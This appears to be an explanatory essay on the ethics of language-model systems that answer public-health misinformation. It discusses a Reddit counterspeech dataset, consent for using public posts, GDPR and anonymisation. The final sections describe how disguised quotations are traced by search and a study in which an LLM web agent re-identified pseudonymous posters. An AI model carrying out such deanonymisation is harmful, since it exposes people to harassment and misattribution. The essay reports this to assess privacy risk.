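# Ethics of using language models to answer public-health misinformation

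## How systems that answer health misinformation are built, and who they affect

Health misinformation is any health claim that is false or misleading by the best evidence at the time, whatever the speaker intends. Someone who posts that vaccines cause autism is spreading misinformation whether they are lying or sincerely worried about their child. A social-media company can delete the post, and anyone who reads it can reply. Counterspeech means answering a harmful or false post with facts or argument instead of removing it.

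Doctors, fact-checkers and ordinary users write counterspeech by hand, and they cannot keep up with health misinformation. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the word "infodemic" for the surge of information, accurate and false, that reaches the public during an outbreak. *Ethical Considerations in Infodemic Management* (Germani, Spitale and colleagues, 2024) reviews 103 publications on how health authorities should respond to an infodemic, and lists privacy, autonomy and the risk of censorship among the open problems. Several research groups have tried to speed up counterspeech by using language models to write it.

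A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Developers train it further to follow written instructions, called prompts. Given a false claim and a prompt to rebut it, the model produces a fluent paragraph within seconds. That paragraph may be false, and models sometimes invent facts or references, which researchers call hallucination. Many systems therefore search for relevant documents first and add what they find to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

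Most projects of this kind follow the same steps. Researchers collect posts and pay people to label which ones contain misinformation. They train a classifier, a program that learns from those labels to sort further posts. Then they retrieve evidence, generate a reply and have people or other models rate it. Some may then deploy the system to answer real people.

### One system from start to finish

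*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (Anik, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that covers every step except the last. The six researchers, who worked at the University of North Texas, took their material from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion boards called subreddits, each with its own topic and rules.

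The dataset contains 4,968 posts and 17,223 comments collected through Reddit's API, mainly about Covid-19, influenza and HIV. They came from keyword searches of fifteen subreddits, including r/science, r/CoronavirusUS, r/conspiracy, r/DebateVaccines, r/vaccinelonghaulers and r/medical_advice. Some keywords, such as "jab" and "vax", point towards vaccine disputes, but others, such as "HIV", "pregnancy", "abortion", "insomnia" and "sick", would also pick up people talking about their own health.

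Labelling is slow and costs money, so the team set aside only 1,000 items and recruited five annotators with backgrounds in information science to label them. The appendix gives slightly different figures, with three annotators independently labelling 480 posts and a second set of three labelling another 499, so at least one person worked in both rounds. The guidelines required them to mark any "false, misleading, or unverified" health claim and to check it against sources such as the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When annotators disagreed, which was fairly often, they discussed the post and consulted fact-checking sites. In the end, 330 posts were labelled as misinformation and 648 as free of it.

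The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over the rest of the collection, where it flagged 831 more posts. Three annotators checked a random sample of 100 machine-labelled posts. The finished dataset holds 1,161 posts marked as misinformation, about seven in ten of them labelled by the classifier. Anik and colleagues put the dataset online, and Anik's web page for the paper (2025) gives its licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which lets anyone copy and reuse the material for any purpose if they credit the source.

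Writing a reply takes five components, which the team calls agents. Each has a single job:

1. One searches a fixed library of documents from the WHO and the US National Institutes of Health.
2. Another searches the live web through DuckDuckGo, using the misinformation post itself as the search query.
3. A third ranks what the searches return and condenses the ten best items into a summary.
4. A fourth writes the reply from that summary. Its prompt asks for an empathetic opening, a simple correction and two or three references to trusted sources, all in under 120 words and in the form of a comment on the post.
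5. The last one rewrites the draft to make it clearer and more polite.

The model behind the writing is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that anybody can download.

The scoring was mostly automatic. One program measured politeness and another measured relevance, while a language model graded how informative each reply was and how well its facts matched the retrieved evidence. Compared with a plain prompt without retrieval, the full system raised politeness from 0.44 to 0.88 and factual accuracy from 0.81 to 0.86, on scales with a maximum of 1. Most of the measured gain was therefore in politeness, and a more careful prompt without retrieval already scored 0.84 on that measure. The final rewriting step raised politeness from 0.79 to 0.88 but lowered informativeness from 0.82 to 0.78.

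People took part again in the final evaluation, which had three rounds. In the first, three annotators scored 100 replies to check the automatic grades. In the second, raters compared replies with and without the final rewrite and preferred the rewritten version 72% of the time. The guidelines for that round asked which reply they would "prefer to use in addressing the misinformation", which put them in the position of the sender. In the third, three annotators read 100 of the collected posts, each with replies from three systems, and picked the most effective reply. They chose the full system's reply in 47% of cases, against 32% and 21% for two simpler systems that each used only one source of evidence.

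The team tested everything on collected posts, and the people who wrote them received no answers. Neither the main text nor the appendix describes any reply posted on Reddit.

In *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)*, White, Gombert and colleagues (2023) describe a WHO system that collects public posts about Covid-19 and sorts them by theme. It collected about 215 million posts between December 2020 and February 2022, and the WHO piloted it in 30 countries and nine languages. Health officials read the aggregated results on a dashboard. The system does not write replies, so its only involvement with the people who post is to collect and analyse what they write.

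### What the researchers state about ethics

After their conclusion Anik and colleagues print an ethics statement of one paragraph. They make these claims in it:

- The study "follows the highest ethical standards", and the team is careful because machine-written replies can affect society.
- The data come from public sources, and "no personally identifiable information is collected or used".
- The team anonymises the identities of social-media users and removes sensitive information before analysis.
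- Annotators remain anonymous, take part voluntarily and earn 15 dollars an hour on average, under rules meant to keep the process "fair and open".
- Language models can carry biases from their training data, and the team uses retrieval so that answers rest on verified facts.
- The replies are not "misleading, confrontational, or harmful", and their politeness should encourage discussion rather than division.
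- The team is open about its models, data sources and evaluation criteria.

A research ethics board does not come up in the paragraph, and neither does permission from the Reddit users.

Statements like this one are common. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,580 ethics statements from papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They found that most consist of disclaimers, such as that the work raises no ethical concerns, that the annotators received fair pay, or that the researchers follow their association's code. Their papers come from a different set of conferences, and the Anik statement mixes disclaimers with precautions, which they classify separately, but its sentence on pay would fit into their collection.

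Ethics statements in other work on the same problem look similar or less thorough. In *Speaking at the Right Level*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built that adjusts its replies to how well a reader understands health information. They write that Reddit is a public forum and that users consent to outside use of their data when they sign up. They say they masked identifying details but concede that somebody might still re-identify the users. Their team overlaps with the first, so their statement is little evidence about the field as a whole. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), on the ethics of research that uses arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers, reports that studies of social-media content largely argue that they need neither consent nor review because the data are public.

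*Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets* (Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh, 2025) has no ethics statement, only a sentence saying that its raters received fair pay. Proferes et al. surveyed 727 studies of Reddit from the decade to 2020 and found that fewer than 15% mentioned any form of ethics review. The ethics paragraph by Anik and colleagues covers more than many papers do.

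### The people affected

The people whose posts are collected are the largest group affected. The Texas team gathered more than 22,000 posts and comments, and 1,161 of them, about one in twenty, ended up in the misinformation dataset. Those posts are publicly labeled as false, in most cases by a program. Researchers also reuse posts that others have collected. Anik and colleagues tested their system on a second dataset of tweets about Covid-19 vaccines that another group had released, and Dhanuka and colleagues drew theirs from an existing collection of about 10,000 anti-vaccine tweets. Someone who wrote one angry message in 2021 may have it answered by several models in several laboratories without knowing about any of them.

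Annotators come next. In the Texas project, each one read close to 500 posts, or nearly 1,000 if they worked in both rounds, and looked up the claims before deciding how to label them. The work took judgment because some posts were satire and others were partly right. The raters at the end of the project do a related job, reading false claims alongside several replies to each.

The recipients of a generated reply are the people it addresses and anyone else who reads it. None of these three counterspeech projects reports sending replies to actual recipients, so each used stand-ins. Anik and colleagues used annotators. Song and colleagues mostly used language models instructed to imitate readers with low, medium or high health literacy, because recruiting real readers is expensive, and then checked some of the ratings against those of people from each group. Dhanuka and colleagues hired four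 raters through Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies, including two chosen because they described themselves as vaccine-hesitant. Those two are probably the closest any of the projects came to the readers a deployed system would address.

Bystanders are the other members of the community, including those who never wrote a collected post and may never read a reply. Publishing a subreddit's name in a list of places to look for misinformation reflects on everyone who uses it. If machines began answering posts there, its volunteer moderators would have to decide whether to allow them. Proferes et al. point out that many subreddits present themselves as small communities rather than public forums, and that their rules often protect members' privacy or safety.

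### The terms of research ethics

A research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. It can ask for changes to a study or refuse to approve it. Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, call such review standard practice for studies with human subjects.

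A human subject is a person whom research rules protect in a given study. Under the US rules, that status depends on whether researchers deal with the person directly or use identifiable private information, so a study can affect people who are not human subjects. Institutions can treat similar material differently. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, was found in review not to be human subjects research. *What Parents Can See* (2026), another Reddit study on nearly the same subject, received board approval after review.

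Informed consent is agreement to take part in a study, given without pressure and with an accurate understanding of what the study involves. It covers only what the person agreed to, so an annotator who consents to label posts has not consented to take part in a study of how annotators behave.

These rules rest on three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979. The *Discussion Guide and Transcript* from PRIMR, an American organisation for people who work in research oversight, calls the report a foundational document in research ethics. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and giving extra protection to those who are less able to, such as children. Informed consent follows from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm and making the benefits outweigh the risks as much as possible. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits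 from it, and it would count against a study that exposed one community to the risks and gave the benefits to another.

Researchers can apply the principles even where no board requires it. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) analysed Reddit posts about discrimination in hiring and did not need IRB approval. The researchers asked the ethics committee for informal advice anyway, and used the three principles to weigh the benefits of the work against the risks to the people who had posted. Writers on public health use almost the same terms. Germani and colleagues list equity, justice, beneficence and respect for autonomy, and add procedural demands such as transparency and involving the community concerned.

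The principles can conflict. Releasing a labelled dataset supports beneficence because it helps other groups produce more accurate replies, but it raises a concern under respect for persons because it shares the words of people who may have had no say in the release.

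## Whether public posts may be used without their authors' consent

It is normal for research on social media to go ahead without permission from the people who wrote the posts. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025), a study of r/conspiracy, which is also one of the subreddits in the Texas project, gives the usual reasons: the posts were already visible, and the researchers had no direct contact with users. The full argument goes roughly like this:

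1. The post is public, so anyone can read it.
2. Someone who posts in public has no reasonable expectation of privacy.
3. The researchers copy and analyse the post without contacting its author.
4. Researchers need consent only if they intrude on someone's privacy or interact with that person.
5. Therefore they do not need consent to use the post.

Researchers rarely state the fourth step, but the conclusion does not follow without it. US rules use much the same reasoning to decide who counts as a human subject. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of how people with ADHD describe managing their time, relies on those rules, but its ethics section adds that people keep privacy interests in public posts, particularly where they discuss stigmatised conditions under pseudonyms. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* makes nearly the same concession, so even researchers who benefit from the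 argument seem to doubt that it is complete.

### Testing the argument

Anyone can read a post on a public subreddit, but a thread in a small support forum may have only a few dozen readers. The Texas team copied more than 22,000 posts and comments, sorted them by whether they were false and put the result online. This gave the public something new, a ready-made list of Reddit users' false health claims.

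Some posts also stop being public. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* started from an archive of 388,108 posts on r/jobs from 2019 to 2023. After the researchers dropped those the archive marked as deleted or removed, 216,441 were left. Moderators removed some of the missing posts, but a post that was public when it was collected may well be gone by the time a paper appears.

The claim about privacy has some legal support. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the law on social-media research, cites precedents for the view that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in publicly accessible content. But that phrase conflates whether authors should expect strangers to read their posts, which they clearly should, with whether they may object to a particular use of them. Defenders of using posts without consent often compare social media to a public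 park, where a researcher can watch people without asking. In Lab Manager's *The Data Debacle*, Nicholas Proferes, who studies how researchers use social media, rejects the comparison because someone in a park can see the observer and walk away, whereas "Twitter is a one-way mirror."

Song and colleagues rely instead on the terms that Reddit users accept when they sign up. Users cannot learn what a study involves from terms written years before it, and few people read them. In *Ethical principles for infodemiology and infoveillance studies concerning infodemic management*, which deals specifically with research on health misinformation, Lotto, Hanjahanja-Phiri and colleagues (2023) accept that user agreements cover consent in a legal sense, but say that people often do not expect public-health bodies to use their posts.

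Collecting posts involves no contact with the people who wrote them. In a counterspeech project, contact may come later, since the system is meant to reply to people. Researchers can also affect people they never contact, for example by publishing a label that says someone spread misinformation.

The unstated assumption that only intrusion or interaction calls for consent seems too narrow, because respect for persons also gives people some say in what others do with their words. Always requiring consent would be worse. Historians quote pamphlets and journalists quote senators without asking, and if speakers could veto analysis of what they say in public, the most dishonest ones would be the hardest to study. Whether researchers need consent therefore has to depend on the post and on what they do with it.

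### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, proposed in 2004, explains why a public post can still raise a privacy problem. People share information in particular settings, such as a clinic, a school or a family, and each setting has norms about who may pass on what to whom. On her account, someone violates privacy by passing on information in a way that breaks the norms of the setting where people shared it, whether or not the information was secret. Judging a case requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on (for example, in confidence or in exchange for help).

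Suppose a mother writes in a support forum that her son had a seizure the night after a vaccination. She believes the vaccine caused it and asks whether other parents have seen the same thing. She posts under a username and hopes for sympathy and advice. A research team then collects the post, which is labeled as misinformation and read by annotators, engineers and anyone who downloads the dataset. None of these readers is there to help her, and her son had no part in the decision to post or collect it.

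By contrast, a politician who posts under her own name that vaccines cause autism wants to reach as many people as possible, and everyone involved expects journalists to quote her and opponents to answer. A research team that collects her post and labels it false is doing roughly what critics of politicians have always done. Contextual integrity distinguishes her post from the earlier one, whereas the standard argument treats them alike because both are public.

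The Texas project collected posts from both kinds of setting. People post on r/DebateVaccines to argue and can expect strangers to contradict them. Judging by their names, r/medical_advice and r/vaccinelonghaulers are for people to describe symptoms and ask for help. A team could reasonably use posts from r/DebateVaccines without consent and still hesitate to use posts from the other two.

A weakness of the theory is that almost any new use of information breaks some existing norm, and existing norms are sometimes bad. Nissenbaum answers that we should favour existing norms by default, but a new practice can override them if it better serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral values. A counterspeech team could argue that good answers to vaccine rumours protect children, which the parents in the forum also want. This is a serious reason, but it would be stronger if someone had shown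 that the replies help the people who receive them.

### What users think

Norms depend partly on what people think, so surveys can help identify them. In July 2016, Proferes and Casey Fiesler surveyed Twitter users recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Their main results, published in 2018, cover 268 people with public accounts. Of these, 61% had not known that researchers use tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. Only 14% said they would refuse if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, while 53% said they would agree and the rest said it depended. Many people apparently want to be asked even though they would probably say yes.

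Their answers also shifted a great deal with the circumstances:

| If a study used one of your tweets and... | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| only a computer program analysed it | 17% |
| it was one among millions | 21% |
| the paper quoted it without your name | 26% |
| researchers read it themselves | 37% |
| it was one of a few dozen | 47% |
| they told you afterwards | 50% |
| you had since deleted it | 64% |
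| they never told you | 67% |

The Texas project falls in several rows. A classifier read most of the posts, which people mind least, but annotators read about a thousand of them closely, and the ethics statement doesn't mention telling the people who wrote them. Some respondents also said their view would change if a study made them look bad, and a misinformation label would do that.

In 2019 researchers at the University of Maryland used a more careful method with 350 American Facebook users. Each person rated 35 randomly assembled scenarios on scales from 0 to 100, so the researchers could separate the effects of different details. Awareness had the largest effect. People rated the use of their data as most appropriate when researchers got consent first (46 on average) and least appropriate when nobody ever told them (42). The gap was small, and both averages were below the middle of the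 scale. Health science was the most acceptable field and computer science one of the least, so people might accept a counterspeech project more readily if it were described as health science than as computer science.

Newer evidence comes from real requests for consent. In *Who consents to sharing their tweets with researchers?*, Gaughan, Cernat and colleagues asked respondents in six election surveys in five countries for their Twitter/X usernames so that the team could collect their posts. Of 26,756 respondents between 2020 and 2024, 7,891 used the site, and 71% of those agreed. The US rate fell from 73% in 2020 to 64% in 2024. These people had already agreed to take a survey, so the general public would probably be less willing.

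Attitudes to AI development are much more hostile. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who work on AI. When asked whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders, 90% of the public and 64% of the practitioners said no. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact figures do not generalize well, and the question was about companies and copyright. The results still suggest that people who would help a researcher might object to having their posts used to train a model.

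### Whether agreeing to be studied covers building a tool

That difference matters for counterspeech because the posts are used to build a product as well as to inform a study. The Texas team used them to train its classifier and test its replies, and sent them as queries to an outside search engine. The finished product would argue with people who share the posters' views.

Someone who agrees to let a sociologist study why parents distrust vaccines has not agreed to let their posts be used to build a language model that answers vaccine misinformation. A vaccine-sceptical parent would probably care most about the purpose. So a team building such a tool cannot assume that people who say in surveys that they are comfortable with "research" would also accept this use. If the team asks for consent, it has to say what the tool is for.

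One reasonable reply is that doctors learn from their patients' mistaken beliefs and write better leaflets as a result, and nobody thinks they need each patient's permission. A person who makes a factual claim in public also invites a factual answer, and has no right to stop others from preparing a good one. This reply seems right for general lessons drawn from many posts, but it is less convincing when a project copies and republishes people's exact words. It also does not settle whether recipients must agree before a machine tries to persuade them.

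### The case against asking

Lotto and colleagues call individual consent unfeasible for datasets with hundreds of thousands of entries, which is hard to dispute for the largest projects. Nobody could have written to everyone behind the 215 million posts that passed through the WHO's platform. But the Texas team marked only 1,161 posts as misinformation, and a team could write to that many people before publishing their posts. It is unclear whether enough of them would answer.

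Asking for consent can also be an intrusion. *What Parents Can See* justifies not asking partly by noting that the researchers would have had to approach people, many of them minors, about sensitive disclosures. The problem is worse with misinformation, because an honest request would have to tell the mother in the support forum that researchers consider her post false and want to publish it as an example. She might well find that more upsetting than never hearing from them. *Crossing Margins* (2024), a study of Reddit complaints about apps, adds the worry that asking would change how people behave.

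Asking for consent can also bias the sample. Gaughan and colleagues found that X users who agreed to share their posts were on average younger, less worried about privacy and less attentive to politics than those who refused, but posted about politics more often. In the United States, the link with privacy concern appeared only in 2024. A classifier trained on volunteers' posts might therefore miss the kinds of posts written by people who refuse, and people who distrust health authorities seem especially likely to refuse a request from a public-health project. Gaughan and colleagues also point out that surveys let researchers estimate and correct for these biases, because they know something about the people who refused. Collecting posts without consent does not give a representative sample either, because X users in the same surveys were richer, better educated and more often male than the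 population.

People can also consent without giving the decision much thought. *How do survey respondents decide whether to consent to data linkage?* (2026) reports experiments with five samples in which researchers asked people for permission to link their answers to official records. Only about a third said they had thought the decision through. These respondents understood the request better and agreed more often. Consent may therefore justify a project less than its researchers hope, though this is a reason to improve how they ask for it.

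Forman (2024) argues in *Four Key Questions to Guide Human Rights–based Social Listening during Infodemics* that "social listening", the monitoring of public conversation for health purposes, breaches human-rights standards when it collects data without people's knowledge or explicit consent. Taken literally, this would probably rule out the WHO's platform. But Forman also recognises that leaving an infodemic unanswered puts lives at risk, and accepts limits on rights if those limits are necessary, proportionate, temporary and non-discriminatory. Under those tests, counting themes across millions of posts is much easier to defend than publishing a parent's words.

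### Alternatives that researchers already use

Asking each author for consent works on a small scale. Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *FICSIM*, wanted stories from the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own to test how well language models judge similarity between texts. The site already allows academics to collect data about stories, but the team asked every author for permission anyway, by leaving a comment on each story that led to a full explanation and a consent form. They promised not to train models on the stories and to remove any story on request, at any time. They collected 90 stories, but their account was suspended for spam, although the site's staff had approved the method. The team stopped collecting and advised others against repeating the process exactly. They had also promised not to criticise the stories, which a misinformation project cannot promise about the posts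 it uses.

In data donation, participants download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) recommends letting participants choose which platforms, types of data and periods to include, and asking only for what the study needs. This gives people control over what they share, but it includes only those who volunteer.

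Researchers can consult a community as a whole, most obviously by asking its moderators. A subreddit's moderators could tell a team that members would hate the project, but they cannot consent on members' behalf. *Crossing Margins* decided against treating moderators' agreement as a substitute for members' consent because nobody elects moderators. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which a small group hears from different parties about a planned use of data, then decides whether to agree and on what conditions. For vaccine forums, the group would have to include people who distrust vaccines to represent those whose posts would be used.

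Notifying people is easier than getting their consent. Lotto and colleagues suggest open lists of current studies, so that communities can find out how researchers use their data. Few people would look at such a list, but a post in the subreddit would reach more of them. The Twitter survey suggests that telling people afterwards helps a little, since 50% of respondents were uncomfortable with that, compared with 67% who were uncomfortable with not being told at all.

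The results of an opt-out system depend on who has to act. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries for signals that refuse AI training. Between 0.7% and 3.8% had one, depending on the country. The signal appeared on 60% to 95% of a web platform's sites when the platform set it by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. The study covered website owners, and Reddit users may behave differently, but it would be a mistake to read silence as agreement. An opt-out is meaningful only if people know about it and can use it easily.

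Researchers can honour a deletion without asking the author to do anything more. *r/ADHD* left out posts that authors had deleted or moderators had removed before archiving, and paraphrased only posts confirmed to be still visible when the paper was written. Deleting a post is about as clear a sign as a public poster can give that they don't want it used, and 64% of the Twitter respondents were uncomfortable with research on deleted tweets. Deletions are harder to honour once a dataset has been released. If the mother deletes her post next year, copies of the dataset on other people's computers will still contain it.

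### What European data-protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, even in public posts. Oh and colleagues explain that almost everything a research team does with posts, from collecting to publishing, counts as processing that needs a legal basis. Consent is one such basis. Universities can often rely on the public interest instead, while private organisations must usually show that their interests are legitimate and justify the intrusion. Researchers can therefore often proceed without consent, but they may collect only what the project needs, so they cannot copy whole subreddits in case some posts turn out to be useful. Oh and colleagues think projects of this kind also nearly always need a formal assessment of the risks to the people concerned.

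Article 9 forbids processing health data unless an exception applies. Oh and colleagues note that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, the article covers any data from which a protected trait could be inferred, even if the inference is wrong. A post about numbness after a second vaccine dose is clearly covered. Posts that attack vaccine mandates may reveal political opinions, which Article 9 also protects.

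One exception covers data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice interpreted this strictly, requiring people to have chosen explicitly, and with full knowledge, to make the data available to an unlimited number of others. The politician's post easily meets this standard, but the mother's probably does not. She may have had only other parents in mind, and the health data are her son's, so the person concerned has not made them public.

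A second exception allows scientific research if EU or national law provides for it and the researchers take suitable safeguards, so the rules differ between member states. The GDPR also lets countries limit some individual rights, such as the right to object, when those rights would seriously impair the research.

Under the GDPR, researchers who get personal data from somewhere other than the person it describes must inform that person, normally within a month. They must say who they are, why they want the data, where they found it and what rights the person has. They need not notify people individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the GDPR gives research as a likely case. They must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. Publishing a paper and a download link may not be enough, since neither necessarily explains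 how Reddit users can object.

It is unclear whether any of this binds the Texas team. Oh and colleagues say the GDPR covers the data of people in the EU wherever the researchers are, but the regulation is narrower. It applies to organisations outside the EU when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Collecting old posts once might or might not count as monitoring. The GDPR would clearly apply to a European team doing the same work.

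### Platform terms

A researcher who follows a platform's terms has the platform's permission to use a post but not its author's, because the terms are a contract between the platform and each user. Reddit allows non-commercial research under its Public Content Policy, but since 2023 it has restricted large-scale collection, and many researchers now work from third-party archives. EU copyright law lets research organisations analyse content they have lawful access to even if a platform's terms forbid it, according to Oh and colleagues, but it does not give companies that right.

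*What Parents Can See* points out that, under Reddit's terms, authors keep ownership of what they write. This makes the open licence on the Texas dataset look doubtful, because a team can license its own labels but not other people's posts to which it holds no rights. *What Parents Can See* plans to release its code and a list of post numbers but withhold the text and labels, because labelled posts would make it easier to profile individual teenagers.

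## What anonymising social-media posts does and does not protect

*What Parents Can See* protects the teenagers it studied by keeping their words out of circulation. Anik and colleagues put their dataset online and rely on anonymisation instead. Researchers use that word for several procedures that protect people to very different degrees. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, avoids it altogether as "far too an assured word", given how often it has turned out to be wrong. Four procedures need separating:

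- Removing direct identifiers means deleting details that name a person or account by themselves, such as a username or a link to a profile.
- Pseudonymisation means replacing those details with codes. Someone with further information can still tie the data to a person.
- Disguise means rewording or altering a quoted post so that a search does not lead back to its author.
- Anonymisation means changing data so that nobody can identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use.

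### One post under each procedure

Imagine that the mother in the support forum wrote this (invented) post under the username saltmarsh_mum:

> Our Finn had a fit the night after his MMR. Bridge was shut with the floods so next door took us to hospital on his tractor. Docs say coincidence. Coincidence my foot!! That jab gave him epilepsy and nobody at Port Ellery clinic will write it down

Removing the username from a post leaves its text unchanged. Suppose a woman's post mentions a tractor, her son's first name and a clinic. Anyone who pastes the sentence about the tractor into a search engine will probably find the original thread, and with it her username and her other posts. Her son's name and the clinic also remain in the text, because a program that strips out usernames does not remove other identifying details.

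Under pseudonymisation the team replaces saltmarsh_mum with a code such as P0417 and keeps a private list of who is who. The code shows which posts come from the same person, so the team can avoid testing a classifier on people whose posts it was trained on. Pseudonymisation works well for hospital records, where only the hospital can connect the code to the patient. But anyone can use a search engine to trace the text of a public post to its account, so locking the list away or even destroying it achieves little. The code also links all her posts, which together reveal far more about her than a single post does.

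Some research teams replace each username with a code computed from it. Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues (2026) hashed the usernames in *Cyber Exodus*, their study of burnout among cybersecurity workers on Reddit. Hashing runs each name through a formula that turns it into a fixed string of characters. The formula is hard to reverse, but the same name always gives the same string, so someone with a list of Reddit usernames can hash them all and look for matches, unless the researchers mixed in a secret value.

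A disguised version of the post might read: "My toddler had a seizure hours after a vaccination, and because of flooding a neighbour drove us to hospital on his tractor. The doctors call it chance, but I know the vaccine caused his epilepsy." This version removes the clinic, the name and the mother's way of talking, and a search for its wording may well fail to find the original. Anyone in the town who remembers the flood and the tractor will still know who she is. Reagle uses a scale that Amy Bruckman proposed in 2002, on which light disguise changes names but may keep verbatim quotations, while heavy disguise avoids traceable quotations and adds some false details, which here might mean changing the tractor to a boat.

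To anonymise the post, the team would have to reduce it to something like "A parent attributes a child's epilepsy to a routine vaccination", or count it in a total. So many parents have written something similar that the summary would not identify the writer. It would also be nearly useless for building a counterspeech system, because it omits her anger at the clinic and the doctors' dismissal of her, which a decent reply would have to address.

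Rare details can identify people even when there is no text to search for. Reagle describes a Facebook dataset about students at a university whose identity its creators had tried to conceal. Once readers worked out which university it was, they could single out individuals, such as the only student from a particular country. Writing style can also identify someone. "Coincidence my foot!!" identifies nobody on its own, but a few hundred posts labelled with the same code may show habits of spelling and phrasing that match another account.

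### Tracing quotations by search

*Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) examined whether tweets quoted in health research could be traced to the people who posted them. The team searched PubMed for Twitter studies from 2015 and 2016 and analysed 112 papers on population health, of which 81 (72%) quoted at least one tweet. By searching for the quoted words, the team identified at least one account holder in 68 papers, which is 84% of those that quoted tweets and 61% of all 112. In addition, 23 papers printed a username, and only one reported getting consent to disclose identifying information.

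A paper counted if even one quoted tweet could be traced, so the results do not show what proportion of quoted tweets were traceable. The team identified accounts but not necessarily the people behind them, since some presumably used false names. Still, the attack required no skill beyond copying and pasting. Ayers and colleagues add that quoting tweets takes away a choice, because people can delete a tweet or make an account private but cannot withdraw a journal article. They also argue that the quotations added nothing scientifically, since every paper was about populations. That argument is weaker for counterspeech research, where readers can hardly judge a reply without seeing the post it answers.

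Rewording posts protects anonymity less than researchers expect. Reagle tried to find the original messages used in 22 research reports about Reddit, searching with Google, Reddit's own search and a third-party archive. Three of the reports quoted posts word for word and 19 claimed to reword them. Reagle found at least one source for each of the three verbatim reports and for 11 of the 19 reworded ones. In total, Reagle found 38 of the 41 sources in the verbatim reports and a little over a third of those in the reworded reports.

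The failures to disguise posts were mostly careless. One team had added a single adjective to a twenty-word phrase, and another had changed little except the punctuation. Several had named the subreddit and the year, which leaves a searcher with far fewer posts to look through. In one report, the disguise failed because several authors had worked on the text. The reports whose disguises worked had usually drawn on a dozen or more subreddits or rephrased heavily, and at least one team had searched for its own rewordings before publishing.

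Reagle did not try to identify the people behind the accounts, and knew of no research report that had led to harm. But in 2015 a *New York Times* reporter identified and interviewed someone from a study. People can also suffer without anyone learning their legal name, if strangers harass them or they have to abandon a username they have used for years. The risk seems higher for posts labelled as misinformation in a dataset, because some readers will want to mock or argue with whoever wrote them.

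Automatic rewording can leave a post traceable and distort its meaning. In *Spinning words as disguise*, Reagle and Gaur ran ten quotations from fictional Reddit posts through two commercial programs that website owners use to pass off copied articles as new. Google searches still found some of the originals, and one program turned "I told her to stop coming around" into "I told her to stop occurring".

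*Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources* (Reagle and Gaur, 2022) advises replacing unusual words rather than ordinary ones, rearranging sentences, and searching for the reworded text before publication. In the mother's post, the word to replace is "tractor". The paper also suggests drawing on a wide range of forums and dates and not reporting which ones were used. Leaving these out conflicts with ordinary scientific practice, in which a dataset paper is expected to say where the data came from, and the Texas team listed all fifteen of its subreddits.

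Some posts should not be anonymised. Disguising a politician who claims under her own name that vaccines cause autism would shield her from criticism she has invited and stop readers from checking what she said.

### Language models and whole posting histories

The searches described so far start from a quotation. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could identify people from the general content of their posts, with names and links removed. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed the direct identifiers, gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web, and asked it to identify the person.

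The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25, and it declined to guess in 86. (These add up to 337, one short of the total.) Two measures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of guesses that were right. The agent made 226 + 25 = 251 guesses, so its precision was 226/251, or 90%.
- Recall is the share of all the targets that it found, which was 226/338, or 67%.

Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Recall matters most to the people who posted, since it is their chance of being exposed, while precision matters to everyone else because a wrong guess attributes the posts to a stranger. If somebody used an agent with this record to unmask vaccine sceptics, about one in ten of the people it accused would not have written the posts.

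The 67% is probably too high for people who want to stay hidden. Everyone in the sample had published their own identity, and such people are likely to be relaxed about what else they reveal. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe these profiles as much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They argue that precision should carry over better to those accounts, because a cautious attacker can decline to guess. But their two smaller tests on Reddit users give some reason for doubt. Recall ranged from 25% to 52% and precision from 72% to 90%, so in the worse case more than a quarter of the guesses were wrong.

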